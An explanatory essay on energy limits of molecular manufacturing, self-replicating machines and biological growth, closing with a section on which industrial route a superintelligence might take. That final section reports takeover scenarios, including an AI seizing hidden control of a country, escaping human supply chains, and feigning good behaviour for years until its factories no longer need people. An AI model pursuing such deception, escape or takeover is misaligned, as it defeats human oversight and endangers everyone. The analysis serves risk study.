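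Fission is slow to expand because reactors are large and typically take five years or more to build. Suppose a reactor could generate as much energy in five weeks as it took to build, so that r is about 10 per year in the delay formula for industrial growth, λ = r e^(−λT). With a five-year delay between using that energy and getting any power, the number of reactors would double every 14 months. If robots cut the delay to six months, it would double about every three months, still several times slower than Binder's solar power system.

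Fuel also limits fission. Known uranium resources of about 8 million tonnes would meet all present energy demand for around six years in today's reactors, which split less than 1% of the uranium. Breeder reactors, which convert most of the rest into usable fuel, could extend this to centuries. The oceans contain several hundred times more uranium, at a concentration of about three parts per billion.

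Fusion has by far the largest supply. The deuterium in seawater could provide 6 PW for tens of millions of years. But no fusion plant supplies a grid yet, and Binder expects fusion plants to be at least as large and as slow to build as fission reactors.

Heat would limit the use of all three fuels on Earth, however plentiful they are. An extra 6 PW of heat is about 12 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly three times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Generating 6 PW of electricity would release two or three times that much heat, because power stations waste most of the heat they produce. Dark solar film would also warm the planet by absorbing light that bright ground would reflect, but most of the energy it collects would have heated the Earth anyway.

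## Would molecular manufacturing use less energy than industry?

Molecular manufacturing could save energy in three ways. A nanofactory might use less energy per kilogram of product, its products might need less material to do the same job, or they might use energy more efficiently in operation. The saving per kilogram is small for bulk metals, and much else may take more energy to make than it does now. Lighter products could save a good deal of energy. By far the largest calculated gains are in computing.

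### The thermodynamic floor

Separating aluminium from the oxygen in its ore takes a minimum amount of work, whatever the method. The second law of thermodynamics sets this minimum, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, which depends only on the raw material and the product. Binder compared this minimum with the energy industry actually uses for 123 materials. The table shows a few of the values he uses in his solar design.

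| Material | Energy used today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic floor (MJ/kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon steel | 13 | 7 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | Below zero |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Aluminium oxide, as a thin coating | 200 | 0.02 |

Metal production is closer to its theoretical minimum energy use than lists of embodied energy suggest, because those figures usually count the fuel a power station burns instead of the electricity it delivers. The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum, a ratio that decades of engineering have barely changed. A perfect molecular smelter could save about half the energy these plants use. Getting closer to the minimum takes extra equipment, such as more stages of heat recovery, which a fast-growing economy would also have to build.

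Copper seems to offer more room for savings, but its theoretical minimum energy is misleading. The ore contains sulfur, and turning the sulfur into sulfuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper requires. Industry uses most of the energy to crush rock, about 200 tonnes for each tonne of metal. Molecular machines would still have to reach the copper inside the rock, and nobody has worked out how much energy that would take.

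The minimum energy needed to make diamond depends on where the carbon comes from. Diamond holds only about 0.2 MJ/kg more energy than graphite, so making it from coal could in principle take almost no energy. Making it from carbon dioxide in the air would take at least 34 MJ/kg, mostly to break the bonds between carbon and oxygen. Yudkowsky's airborne replicators would need at least this much energy for each kilogram of carbon, which is slightly more than the minimum for aluminium, before any losses.

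### Energy costs of nanofactories

Published figures for molecular manufacturing span more than seven orders of magnitude. Freitas and Merkle report that *Nanosystems* gives about 0.1 MJ/kg for nearly reversible molecular mills and about 100 MJ/kg for the chemical transformations that molecular manufacturing might use. If all the bond energy were lost when placing carbon, the loss would be 56 MJ/kg. Phoenix allows the equivalent of 500 MJ/kg for his factory.

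The lowest figure would be extremely hard to achieve because the machinery would have to recover 99.8% of the energy in the bonds. It comes to about 2 zeptojoules per carbon atom, half the thermal energy kT at room temperature. Phoenix's figure is easier to believe because it allows for ordinary energy losses. In his design, placing one atom takes about 400 bits of instructions, and sending them a few micrometres from the computer to the fabricator uses about 2,000 zeptojoules, twice his estimate for the chemistry. Using more signal rods and moving them more slowly would reduce that loss.

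Early devices could use far more energy. Freitas and Merkle calculate that their first-generation assembler, powered by sound waves, would waste all but about 0.001% of the energy it received and use 3.8 million MJ/kg. (Another passage in their book gives a figure a thousand times lower, but their calculated energy per atom agrees with the higher one.) At that rate, a one-gigawatt power station would take about an hour to supply the energy for one kilogram.

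These figures also leave out the energy needed to make the feedstock, whereas the 76 MJ/kg for aluminium starts from ore. If the carbon came from the air, even a factory that recovered nearly all the bond energy would need more energy per kilogram than a steel mill, though nobody has measured the energy use of molecular manufacturing.

### Why precise processes use so much energy today

Precision is expensive in existing factories. Newer manufacturing methods use between 1,000 and a million times as much energy per pound as traditional industries, according to an MIT News summary of work led by Timothy Gutowski, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Gutowski and Sekulic (2011), in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Resources Used in Manufacturing Processes*, compare 26 processes and find a simple reason for much of the difference. The energy per kilogram is

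w = P/r + k

where P is the power a machine draws just to stay ready, r is the rate at which it processes material, and k is the energy that the process itself needs per kilogram. Many machines draw between 5 and 50 kilowatts whatever they make, but their processing rates differ by ten orders of magnitude. A 20-kilowatt machine that handles 10 kilograms an hour uses about 7 MJ/kg. If it handled one gram an hour, it would use 72,000 MJ/kg.

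Most of that power goes into pumps, vacuum systems, heaters and controls. Even on a car maker's machining line, at most 15% of the electricity went into cutting metal. This overhead matters less in processes that handle more than about 10 kilograms of material an hour, and most of those processes use between 1 and 10 MJ/kg.

Carbon nanotubes, one of the materials that nanofactory designers want to use, are an extreme case of energy-intensive manufacturing. Richard Smalley's laboratory developed a way to grow single-walled nanotubes from hot, compressed carbon monoxide. Heating and compressing each kilogram of gas takes at least 1.29 MJ. Early versions of the process used 45,000 kilograms of gas per kilogram of nanotubes and threw away what didn't react, so each kilogram of nanotubes required at least 58,000 MJ. Recycling the gas reduced the electricity actually used to about 32,000 MJ per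 kilogram of nanotubes.

| Process | Energy (MJ/kg) | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly reversible molecular mills | 0.1 | Calculation |
| Melting iron in an induction furnace | 2–4 | Industrial data |
| Placing carbon and losing all the bond energy | 56 | Calculation |
| Making aluminium from ore | 76 | Industrial data |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | 500 | Calculation |
| Depositing electronic-grade silicon | 1,000 | Industrial data |
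| Growing single-walled nanotubes | 32,000 | Estimate for a real process |
| First-generation assembler | 3,800,000 | Calculation |

The industrial figures for silicon and nanotubes are at least fifteen years old, so current plants may do better, but they are still a reason not to assume that atomic precision takes no extra energy. The high energy use per kilogram comes mainly from low output, which a nanofactory is supposed to avoid by running about 10^17 tips at once. Phoenix's factory would produce 1.3 kilograms an hour, and a machine that drew 5 to 50 kilowatts at that rate would use 14 to 135 MJ/kg. His estimate of 500 MJ/kg is several times higher, so it doesn't assume that the factory would do better than the industrial pattern, though it does assume that all the tips would work in parallel.

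### Lighter products

A nanofactory that used more energy per kilogram could still win if its products were light enough. According to Phoenix, perfect diamond has a tensile strength of 90 to 225 gigapascals (GPa), depending on the direction of the pull, against roughly 1 to 6 GPa for steel. A rod of length L that has to hold a force F needs a mass of

m = FLρ/σ

where ρ is the density of the material and σ its strength.

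A ten-metre steel rod that can hold ten tonnes weighs about 8 kilograms and takes about 100 MJ to make, if the steel has a strength of 1 GPa. A diamond rod with a strength of 90 GPa could hold the same load and weigh 39 grams. Phoenix's factory would use about 20 MJ to make it, a fifth of the energy for the steel rod, even though diamond would take nearly 40 times as much energy per kilogram. If the factory lost only the bond energy, the diamond rod would take about 2 MJ.

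This example favors diamond. With the strongest steel in Phoenix's range, the steel rod would weigh 1.3 kilograms and take 17 MJ to make, slightly less energy than the diamond rod from his factory. He also expects the joints between blocks to keep most of diamond's strength, which nobody has tested. Many parts have to be stiff rather than strong. Diamond is about five times as stiff as steel, so a diamond rod that stretched no more than the original 1 GPa steel rod would weigh about 0.7 kilograms. Phoenix's factory would use about 340 MJ to make it, more than three times the energy needed for that steel rod. Thin parts under compression can also buckle, though Phoenix suggests trusses and water-filled tanks to prevent this.

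Foundations and ballast need weight, so stronger material saves nothing there. Solar collectors could benefit more because they mainly need area. Drexler's proposed sheet weighs 10 grams per square metre, a tenth as much as Binder's film. But at 500 MJ/kg, it would take 5 MJ per square metre to make, compared with 4.1 MJ for the film. The molecular sheet would take much less energy than the film only if the factory lost little more than the bond energy, in which case a square metre would take less than 0.6 MJ.

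### Computing per joule

Better materials often save little energy once a product is running, because little is being wasted. Phoenix expects tiny electrostatic motors to be more than 99% efficient, but large electric motors already exceed 95%. Solar cells could at most about triple their output. Computers have much more room to improve, because today's chips use vastly more energy than physics requires.

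Erasing a bit puts a memory cell that could have been in either of two states into one known state. Because this reduces disorder in the cell, the second law of thermodynamics requires at least kT ln 2 of energy to go into the surroundings as heat. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3×10^-21 joules at room temperature. AI chips in wide use in 2026 perform roughly 2×10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second on about a kilowatt, or around 5×10^-13 joules per operation. That is more than a hundred million times the limit for one bit.

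Each operation uses thousands of logic gates, however, so the chips are not as wasteful as that ratio suggests. With 20,000 gates per operation and one erased bit per gate, the limit would be about 6×10^-17 joules per operation, around 9,000 times less than the chips use. Conventional computers probably can't reach that limit, because thermal noise flips a switch with an energy barrier E with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), so a reliable gate might need to use 40 kT. At 40 kT per gate, the chips' energy use per operation would fall about 150-fold.

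Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing bits. An ordinary NAND gate turns two input bits into one output bit, so the inputs can't always be worked out from the output. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. It passes one bit through unchanged and swaps the other two if that bit is 1. A second swap undoes the first, so the gate can run backwards. It can also do ordinary logic such as AND. If one of the two swappable bits starts at 0, the output in that position is 1 only when both other inputs are 1.

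Computing without erasing leaves extra bits that aren't part of the answer. To clear them without erasing, the computer copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps. The energy used to push the machine's parts forward can return to the power source during the reverse run.

*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a mechanical computer that could work this way. Its main part is a "lock", two hinged parallelograms with a link between them. When one parallelogram leans over, the link sits at the wrong angle for the other and holds it upright. The second part, a "balance", is a bar that the clock pushes in the middle. A lock holds one end still, so the other end moves, and which end moves represents 0 or 1. Combinations of locks and balances can perform any logical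 operation and store data, without gears, springs or sliding parts.

A molecular lock would have about 120,000 atoms, with single chemical bonds for hinges. In simulation, one hinge loses about 2.4×10^-27 joules per operation at 100 million operations a second. A whole lock loses about ten times that, which is still about 100,000 times below the Landauer limit. The energy lost to friction in each operation falls in proportion to speed, so an AI that built ten times as many computers from these locks and ran them at a tenth of the speed would get the same amount of computation for a tenth of the energy.

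*Back to the Future* (2018), a paper that argues for reversible computing, gives the design's calculated performance as 1.28×10^21 floating-point operations per second per watt. That is 8×10^-22 joules per operation, about 600 million times less than the AI chips use, though the ratio is only approximate because the two figures may refer to different numerical precision. Phoenix's much simpler mechanical processor would use about 6×10^-17 joules per sixteen-bit instruction, which would still be thousands of times less than a 2026 chip uses if the operations were comparable.

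The figure for the lock counts only friction in the hinges. Merkle and colleagues assume a clock that drives the parts and recovers the energy, but they do not address its design. On their assumptions about mass and speed, the moving half of a lock has a kinetic energy of about 1.8×10^-20 joules at its fastest, about 700,000 times the friction loss. To keep the calculated efficiency, the clock would have to recover all but about a millionth of this energy on every swing. If it lost 1%, each operation would still use only about a sixteenth of the Landauer limit, but most of the claimed advantage would be gone. Merkle and colleagues also warn that neighbouring hinges could interact and increase the drag. Correcting errors would use energy too, because it means erasing the record of the errors.

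No molecular version exists, and Merkle and colleagues had no working system of any size when they wrote. They proposed a demonstration with 3D-printed parts on pegboard, and estimated that a 2.8-centimetre chip made by existing micromachining could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, as many as Intel's first processor. Seet, Ouldridge and Doye went further in *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits* (2022), simulating a different set of gates with thermal noise. Single components were almost perfectly reversible, and a circuit that adds two bits worked, but it needed several external controls and devices to boost the signal. Reversible computing doesn't require molecular machinery, since researchers at MIT made small reversible electronic processors in the 1990s. But electronic versions lose energy in their wires and transistors, and none has come near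 these calculated figures.

The possible gain would matter most to an AI that mainly wants computation. A 600-million-fold improvement is equivalent to about 29 doublings of its energy supply. Covering all the Earth's land with Binder's solar film would provide about 14 doublings from today's solar output. Even Phoenix's simpler processor would be equivalent to about 13. An AI that wanted as many steel paperclips as possible would gain less than one doubling by reducing the energy used to make steel to the thermodynamic minimum.

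### Storage and transmission

Binder leaves molecular manufacturing out of his solar design but considers whether it could grow much faster. He concludes that a molecular system that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double. Its batteries could hold no more energy than chemical bonds allow, and its power lines would be limited by the same physics of conduction as ordinary ones.

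The table gives his calculated payback times for the same solar power system if perfect chemistry made every material using only the energy that thermodynamics requires. These times leave out the energy needed to build the factories.

| System | Today's processes | Thermodynamic floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 0.4 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
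| 1,000 km of lines, with storage | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km of lines, with storage | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

Binder's conclusion that doubling would take weeks seems slightly too firm for the system with 1,000 kilometres of lines. His figures, counting processing delays but not the energy needed to build factories, imply that this system would double in just under four days if every material took the minimum energy to make, and in about six days if every material took twice that. Building the factories would lengthen these times, though perhaps not by much if they could copy themselves with as little energy as nanofactory designers hope. With 3,000 kilometres of lines, doubling would take more than a week even at the minimum energy.

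A molecular system that did everything locally could avoid most of these limits. The main one left would be the thickness of its solar collectors, and Binder can't rule out an energy supply that doubles every several days. To grow that fast, each patch would have to get its materials nearby and use its power as it arrived, leaving little for a distant smelter or chip factory. Computing would suit such a system fairly well, because slow, efficient computers could be spread under the collectors and stop at night.

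## What does biology show about fast self-replication?

Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself from common materials. A bacterium takes in sugar, salts and a source of nitrogen and builds a second bacterium, including copies of all the machines that built it. The most important of these machines is the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins. A ribosome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* contains about 7,500 amino acids and adds about 20 per second to a growing protein, so it needs just over six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome. The whole cell takes longer to copy itself, about 20 minutes at best, because its ribosomes also have to make all its other proteins.

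### How fast organisms multiply

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | Under 10 minutes | Rich, salty broth at 37 °C |
| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | Warm, well-aired broth of protein fragments and sugar |
| Fastest cyanobacteria (bacteria that live by photosynthesis) | About 2 hours | About 41 °C, constant bright light, extra carbon dioxide |
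| Fruit flies | About 1 day | 29 °C, unlimited food |
| Duckweed, a small floating plant | 1 to 3 days | Warm water full of nutrients |
| Rats | About 6 weeks | Plenty of food and space |

The figures for flies and rats come from Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought. A fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survives, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, which is one doubling every 1.2 days. The note's figure for rats comes from an Indian school textbook.

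Davidson and Hadshar use flies and rats as guides to the fastest possible industry. To be useful, self-copying machines would have to make all the other machines in the economy, and bacteria may be too simple to lead to that. Flies have brains and react to what they sense, so they show that fairly complicated bodies can double in number in days. But flies are weak and limited, so rats are a more cautious guide. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, which they treat as an upper bound on the speed.

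One forum commenter objected that Davidson and Hadshar's bound should be a lower bound, because an animal shows that a certain speed is possible but doesn't rule out a faster one. Davidson and Hadshar's extrapolation also goes past their bound. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does. This is about a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. If robots became easier to make at the rates seen in other industries, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days on pessimistic assumptions, a few hours on middling ones and less than a second on optimistic ones. A doubling time of less than a second is absurd, so learning curves are probably a poor guide to growth on this scale.

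### What the comparison leaves out

Organisms only grow this fast when they are well fed. If one bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in under two days. Beth Gibson and colleagues estimated in 2018 that *E. coli* in the wild takes about 15 hours to double. A laboratory fly also depends on the fields that collect solar energy to grow its food, so a fair comparison with industry has to include those fields.

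Life as a whole grows much more slowly. According to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), living things contain about 1.1×10^15 kilograms of carbon, and photosynthesis adds about 1.2×10^14 kilograms a year. The biosphere therefore takes about nine years to produce its own mass, compared with Binder's estimate of about a year for a fully automated economy. Much of the biosphere is wood, which grows slowly and lasts a long time, so nine years isn't a physical limit.

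Organisms also make different things from factories. They grow shells, bones and glassy skeletons of silica, but none smelts steel or grows the large, pure silicon crystals that chip factories need. Electric eels can deliver a shock, and some seabed bacteria form chains that carry current for a few centimetres, but no organism supplies steady power to machines or sends it across a country. In the fourth part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most of the energy needed to build the long-distance solar power system goes into transmission. Cells don't need transmission because they use energy very close to where they collect it.

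### Photosynthesis and solar cells

Commercial solar panels convert nearly 25% of the energy in sunlight to electricity, far more than plants store. In 2008 Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated that the limit is 4.6% for most plants and 6% for plants such as maize, which concentrate carbon dioxide in their leaves. About half of the energy arrives at wavelengths that leaves can't use. Most of the rest turns into heat while the leaf makes sugar, and the plant then burns some of the sugar to stay alive. Crops typically store about 1% or less over a year, and Freitas's figures imply less than 0.1% for the whole planet, including deserts and ice.

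The comparison is slightly unfair to plants, because a panel produces electricity, while a leaf produces fuel and building material that it can store. In 2016 Chong Liu and colleagues at Harvard combined the two methods. They used electricity to split water and fed the hydrogen to bacteria, which turned carbon dioxide into biomass. They calculated that such a system, powered by ordinary solar panels, could store about 10% of the energy in sunlight, well above the theoretical maximum for any plant.

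Leaves take very little energy to make. Each square metre of a thin leaf has a dry weight of around 50 grams and contains about a megajoule. With an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, a leaf would store that much energy in about six days at an efficiency of 1%, or in 30 hours at the theoretical maximum of 4.6%. At that maximum, and ignoring the stem and roots, a leaf would roughly match Binder's solar film, an ambitious design with an energy payback time of about 29 hours.

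### Are cells already close to the best possible?

If cells are already near the physical limits, artificial replicators can't copy themselves much faster or with much less energy. The LessWrong question *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* quotes Jacob Cannell's claim that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, meaning ones that can't improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, thinks cells work close to the Landauer limit and are therefore already about as good as practical nanorobots can be. He also claims that the brain works near various physical limits, and that eyes do too, since they can detect single photons.

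The Landauer limit applies to cells because building an ordered structure from randomly mixed parts reduces disorder, much as erasing bits does. ATP, the molecule that powers most work in cells, releases almost 30 times the Landauer limit for one bit. The ratio is similar for making proteins. Choosing one of 20 amino acids takes 4.3 bits of information, and the cell uses the equivalent of about four ATP molecules to add it, or roughly 27 times the limit per bit. Some of this extra energy is necessary, because a step that used only slightly more than the limit would often run backwards or go wrong. Cells could therefore be more efficient, but probably by much less than a factor of 30.

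Another reply is that evolution has searched only a small part of what is possible. It works through small changes to organisms that have to survive at every stage, and it has used few materials. The designs it has found also have faults. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in plants, often picks up oxygen instead, and the plant uses energy to repair the damage. In 2019 Paul South and colleagues reported that tobacco plants with a shorter repair process produced about 40% more biomass in field trials. This is evidence against the claim that evolution reliably finds the best design, though it fits the weaker claim that evolution usually gets within a factor of ten of the best.

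Physics also sets a minimum for the heat that copying must release. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived it from the fact that the motions of atoms can, in principle, run backwards. The heat Q has to satisfy

Q ≥ kT [ln(1/p) − ΔS]

where p is the probability that the process would reverse itself in the same amount of time, and ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant k. The less likely a process is to reverse, the more heat it must release. For *E. coli*, reversal would mean that one of two cells turned back into food within 20 minutes. Nobody can calculate the probability of that, so England used the chance that all 1.6 billion bonds between a cell's amino acids would break by themselves, although each typically lasts about 600 years. He got a minimum of about 42 kT per bond. The real bacterium releases about 220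 kT, less than six times as much.

This result supports Cannell on energy but not on speed. By the formula in England's 2012 preprint, dividing a thousand times faster would add only about 14 kT per bond to the minimum. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* reports that bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law of thermodynamics. Durability also raises the minimum. England calculates that one self-copying RNA molecule has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole to double in an hour, and the reaction provides about 10. DNA lasts millions of times longer and would have to release 16, so it couldn't copy itself that fast by the same reaction. A diamond replicator would probably have an even higher minimum per bond.

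The estimate for *E. coli* is rough. The preprint put the bacterium's heat at less than three times the minimum, and the published paper put it at less than six times. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) derives England's basic relation differently, which suggests that the general physics is sound. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) objects to the estimate of p, arguing that death is not birth in reverse and that nobody can estimate how likely a true reversal is. It adds that a living cell gives off heat even when it isn't copying itself.

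Still, *E. coli* is efficient compared with nanofactory designs. Its 220 kT per bond comes to about 5 MJ per kilogram of dry cell, less than a tenth of the 56 MJ/kg that a nanofactory would lose if it wasted all the bond energy when placing carbon. But the bacterium has an easier task, because its broth contains amino acids that other organisms have already made.

In 2023 a chemistry blogger argued that artificial microscopic replicators wouldn't outperform cells. The argument overlaps with Jones's case for soft machinery but goes through the proposed improvements one by one. Metal parts would corrode, and a machine that added metal atoms to a surface in air or water would end up with oxide. Without liquid inside the machine, small parts would stick together, and a vacuum there would leak whenever material came in. With water inside, the machine would need catalysts that can grip a molecule,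 change shape and let go. Anything flexible enough to do that shakes violently at room temperature, so a mechanical arm couldn't use it to place atoms precisely.

The replicator would therefore need enzymes and a ribosome to make them, and its arms would be useful only for building more arms. A diamond shell would also make it hard to get the copy out, because nothing can remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperatures.

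Several of these steps assume there is only one way to do something. Commenters replied that electricity or mechanical motion could carry energy into a sealed vacuum, and that the simulated tools for placing carbon don't resemble enzymes. In the Ottawa experiments, researchers have since placed carbon on silicon with fairly rigid tools, so flexible catalysts aren't the only way to control a reaction. But those experiments needed an elaborate microscope and a temperature of 4 K, so they don't show that a replicator drifting in the air could work.

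The blogger's case is therefore fairly strong against free-living machines that would compete with bacteria, but much weaker against a nanofactory supplied with purified feedstock, electricity and cooling. A nanofactory could copy itself more slowly than a bacterium and still be worth building if it made products that cells can't, such as very efficient computers.

### How sunlight and heat limit free-living replicators

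Free-living replicators would also face limits that don't depend on the details of their chemistry. Freitas calculates how long a solar-powered sphere of radius R would take to collect the energy for a copy of itself:

t = 4ρER / (3feI)

Here ρ is the sphere's density, E the energy needed per kilogram, f the fraction of its surface that collects light, e its efficiency and I the intensity of the sunlight. He assumes a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, an energy of 100 MJ/kg, half the surface collecting light, an efficiency of 10% and sunlight of 100 to 400 watts per square metre. A sphere with a radius of one micrometre then needs roughly 4 to 15 hours of light to copy itself. A sphere with a tenth of that radius would need a tenth of the time because it has ten times as much surface per kilogram.

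Freitas also gives a formula for the time the larger sphere would need to collect its carbon from the air. With the values he lists, it gives about 12 seconds, not the 12,300 seconds (about 3.4 hours) he reports. He apparently entered the volume of a mole of gas in litres instead of cubic metres, which makes his answer a thousand times too large. Sunlight would therefore be a much tighter limit than carbon. Other elements could still slow replication, and Freitas estimates that a shortage of sulfur could make some published designs take up to 41 times longer to copy themselves. A lack of iron similarly limits the growth of algae in parts of the open ocean.

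Exponential growth would end when the replicators began to shade one another. For airborne spheres one micrometre in radius, Freitas puts this point at about 1.4 billion tonnes worldwide, which would use only about 0.2% of the carbon in the air. From then on, total production would stay roughly constant no matter how quickly a single replicator copied itself. He assumes that replicators on the ground, covering all the continents, could collect about 6 PW, the same as Binder's film would at that coverage. At 100 MJ/kg, they could produce about 5 billion tonnes a day, more than twice the world's yearly steel output.

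Replicators that used stored chemical energy wouldn't have to wait for sunlight, but their heat would have to radiate into space. In Freitas's simple model, the Earth radiates about 10 PW more when its surface warms by 4 °C. If replicators used 100 MJ to build each kilogram, they could produce the mass of all living things in about 20 months with that much warming. The real warming would probably be greater, because the model leaves out greenhouse gases. At 0.1 MJ/kg, the lowest energy figure from *Nanosystems*, production could be a thousand times faster for the same warming, but Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

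### Engineered organisms as workers

An AI could also redesign living things and use them as workers or builders. Companies already grow engineered microbes in tanks to make insulin and industrial enzymes. Advocates of much more ambitious bioengineering think it would be easier than building diamondoid machinery because cells already work. A biological workforce could also grow faster than an industry of ordinary robots, since animals don't need chip factories or long supply chains to reproduce.

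In one advocate's proposal, developed in forum comments, AI-designed animals about the size of fruit flies would double their mass every one to three days on cheap feed. A few would grow into a billion tonnes in around 100 days. They would then join together and turn into large animal robots through something like metamorphosis. AIs running on ordinary computers would control these robots remotely and use them to build mines, factories and power plants.

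The growth figures are consistent, since a fly weighs about a milligram and about 60 doublings would turn that into a billion tonnes. Feeding the animals would be harder, because even if they turned half of their dry feed into dry body mass, the last doubling would take about 300 million tonnes of feed in about two days. That is about a tenth of the world's yearly grain harvest. Farm waste might supply some of the feed, if the animals could digest it.

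Critics also raised the problem of waste heat. If the animals burned the other half of their feed, they would give off about 20 watts per kilogram, more than fifteen times the rate of a resting person. A tightly packed mass without cooling would warm by about 20 °C an hour. The animals would have to spread out while they grew, then merge and rebuild themselves slowly enough not to overheat.

Merging many small animals into a larger one would go far beyond known biology. Metamorphosis rebuilds the body of one insect, and no known animal forms from millions of others. The closest precedent may be a slime mould in which up to about 100,000 single-celled amoebae crawl together to form a slug a few millimetres long. Larger and more sophisticated animals also tend to reproduce more slowly, and nobody has shown that merging small ones could avoid this.

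The workers would also have to follow instructions. Davidson and Hadshar point out that there is no code for giving a fruit fly arbitrary orders, whereas a computer chip can run any program. Sasha Rayshubskiy's team at the Rowland Institute at Harvard did manage to steer real fruit flies along chosen routes, using genetic changes and visual or scent cues ("fly microbots" paper, *PNAS*, 2025). The flies "wrote" words on the floor and hauled objects nearly as heavy as themselves. At that rate, it would take about a billion flies to drag a tonne, and assembling a machine would be far harder than following a route.

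Designing the first working animal would probably be the hardest part. The advocate expects AIs to do the equivalent of 100 to 200 years of research on simulating whole organisms, so they could find most design errors without waiting for an animal to grow. A sceptic replied that some faults appear only after weeks or months, and that simulations may fail for organisms unlike any that researchers have measured. By analogy, the sceptic doubted that two centuries of studying only British weather would be enough to predict American weather well. The advocate answered that the simulations would also draw on general laws of chemistry and physics. As with mechanosynthesis, the disagreement is over how far calculation can replace experiments, though biologists have far more data to start from.

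Even a working design might speed up industry less than the flies' doubling time suggests. In Binder's model, robots and their computers add only about a month to the time an automated economy takes to double. Most of the remaining time goes into copying other equipment and buildings, which animals could help build but couldn't grow.

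## Which route would a superintelligence take first?

A new superintelligence would start in a world with power stations, factories, laboratories and billions of workers, but no nanofactories. In almost every account, its first steps would use conventional industry, and even Yudkowsky's example begins with an order for custom proteins. People disagree about how much more industry the AI would have to build before molecular machinery could drive growth instead.

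| Constraint | Molecular manufacturing | Conventional industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed today | Experiments on single molecules | A world economy that uses 18 TW |
| Wait before it helps | Unknown, perhaps weeks, perhaps decades | None, though fast growth takes years to begin |
| Visibility | Low until replicators spread | High from the start |
| People needed | A few laboratories and suppliers | Most of the supply chain, until robots can run it |
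| Cost of failure | Lost time and nothing to show for it | Most of the factories stay useful |

### Molecular manufacturing first

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to turn to molecular manufacturing early, mainly because it would free the AI from human supply chains. A writer on LessWrong gives the argument in more detail. Ordinary robot factories take up space and attract attention, so people could stop the project halfway. Until the factories worked, the AI would also depend on a few data centres and on a power grid that people run. Microscopic replicators with their own energy supply might need only a small laboratory to start. They could eventually build better computers too, which would help the AI stay ahead of rival systems.

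Designing nanotechnology might not take a superintelligence long. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware. At that speed, 60 years of thought would take about two days. They also point out, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, that human researchers are already trying to make artificial ribosomes, which could be a step toward nanotechnology.

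One engineer objected in a forum thread that somebody still has to build the first replicator. That might mean building a molecular assembler first, or, if the replicator requires very long strands of DNA, it may mean building better machines for making DNA. As an example, the engineer recalled that Pfizer was trying to cut the time for each batch of its mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 from 15 weeks to 8, even with the whole production line in place. Some of those weeks went into quality checks that an AI might skip, but specialised production is slow even after the design work is finished.

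A working replicator also wouldn't make the AI independent straight away. Before the self-copying machines could keep a data centre running, they would have to produce power equipment, computers and something that can do repairs. A commenter on the forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* notes that synthetic biology, probably the easiest kind of molecular machinery to start with, offers no obvious way to make AI chips.

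### Factories first

An AI could expand conventional energy and manufacturing by selling things, since robots that do warehouse work and data centres that maintain themselves have obvious customers.

Knowing that many readers doubt molecular manufacturing, the LessWrong writer also worked out a scenario without it. An AI gains hidden control of one country and has robots build more robots there, creating an economy that the writer expects to approach the size of the world's. The writer thinks this might take about a year. That seems far too short, since Binder's model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives more than two years for the first doubling alone.

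A commenter replied that the AI wouldn't need secrecy, because people who saw its factories would take them for a successful business. In this scenario, companies would buy the robots and help with any work the robots couldn't yet do. The robot sector would grow until it could outbid everyone else for land, security and political influence.

Another commenter, on *If Drexler Is Wrong*, expects an AI with no better tools than robot factories to behave well for years. People might conclude that they had given it the aims they intended, and would learn the truth only when the factories could run without them. But the commenter also thinks this slow route might give people two or three chances to correct a mistake. Governments can react quickly to a danger they recognise. Binder mentions that the US government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release,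 because of AI models' current hacking abilities. An AI that relied on factories would have to avoid causing that kind of alarm for years.

Factories could also supply the laboratories and computers that molecular research needs. One argument in the same discussion is that any superintelligence running on today's chips may be too weak to design nanotechnology, in which case it would first have to build many more chips, which could take years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, seems to expect a similar order. According to the summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he thinks the main bottleneck after human-level AI will be physical embodiment and infrastructure, and that a rapid economic transformation will overcome it.

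An AI on this route would need human cooperation at first, because without it the AI's robots and data centres would run short of spare parts. Forum commenters disagree about how serious the shortage would be. Some think the machines would fail within weeks or months. Others think a few robots could salvage enough from cars and rooftops to build more robots. A sceptic replied that each round of salvage would produce clumsier robots and wear out the originals.

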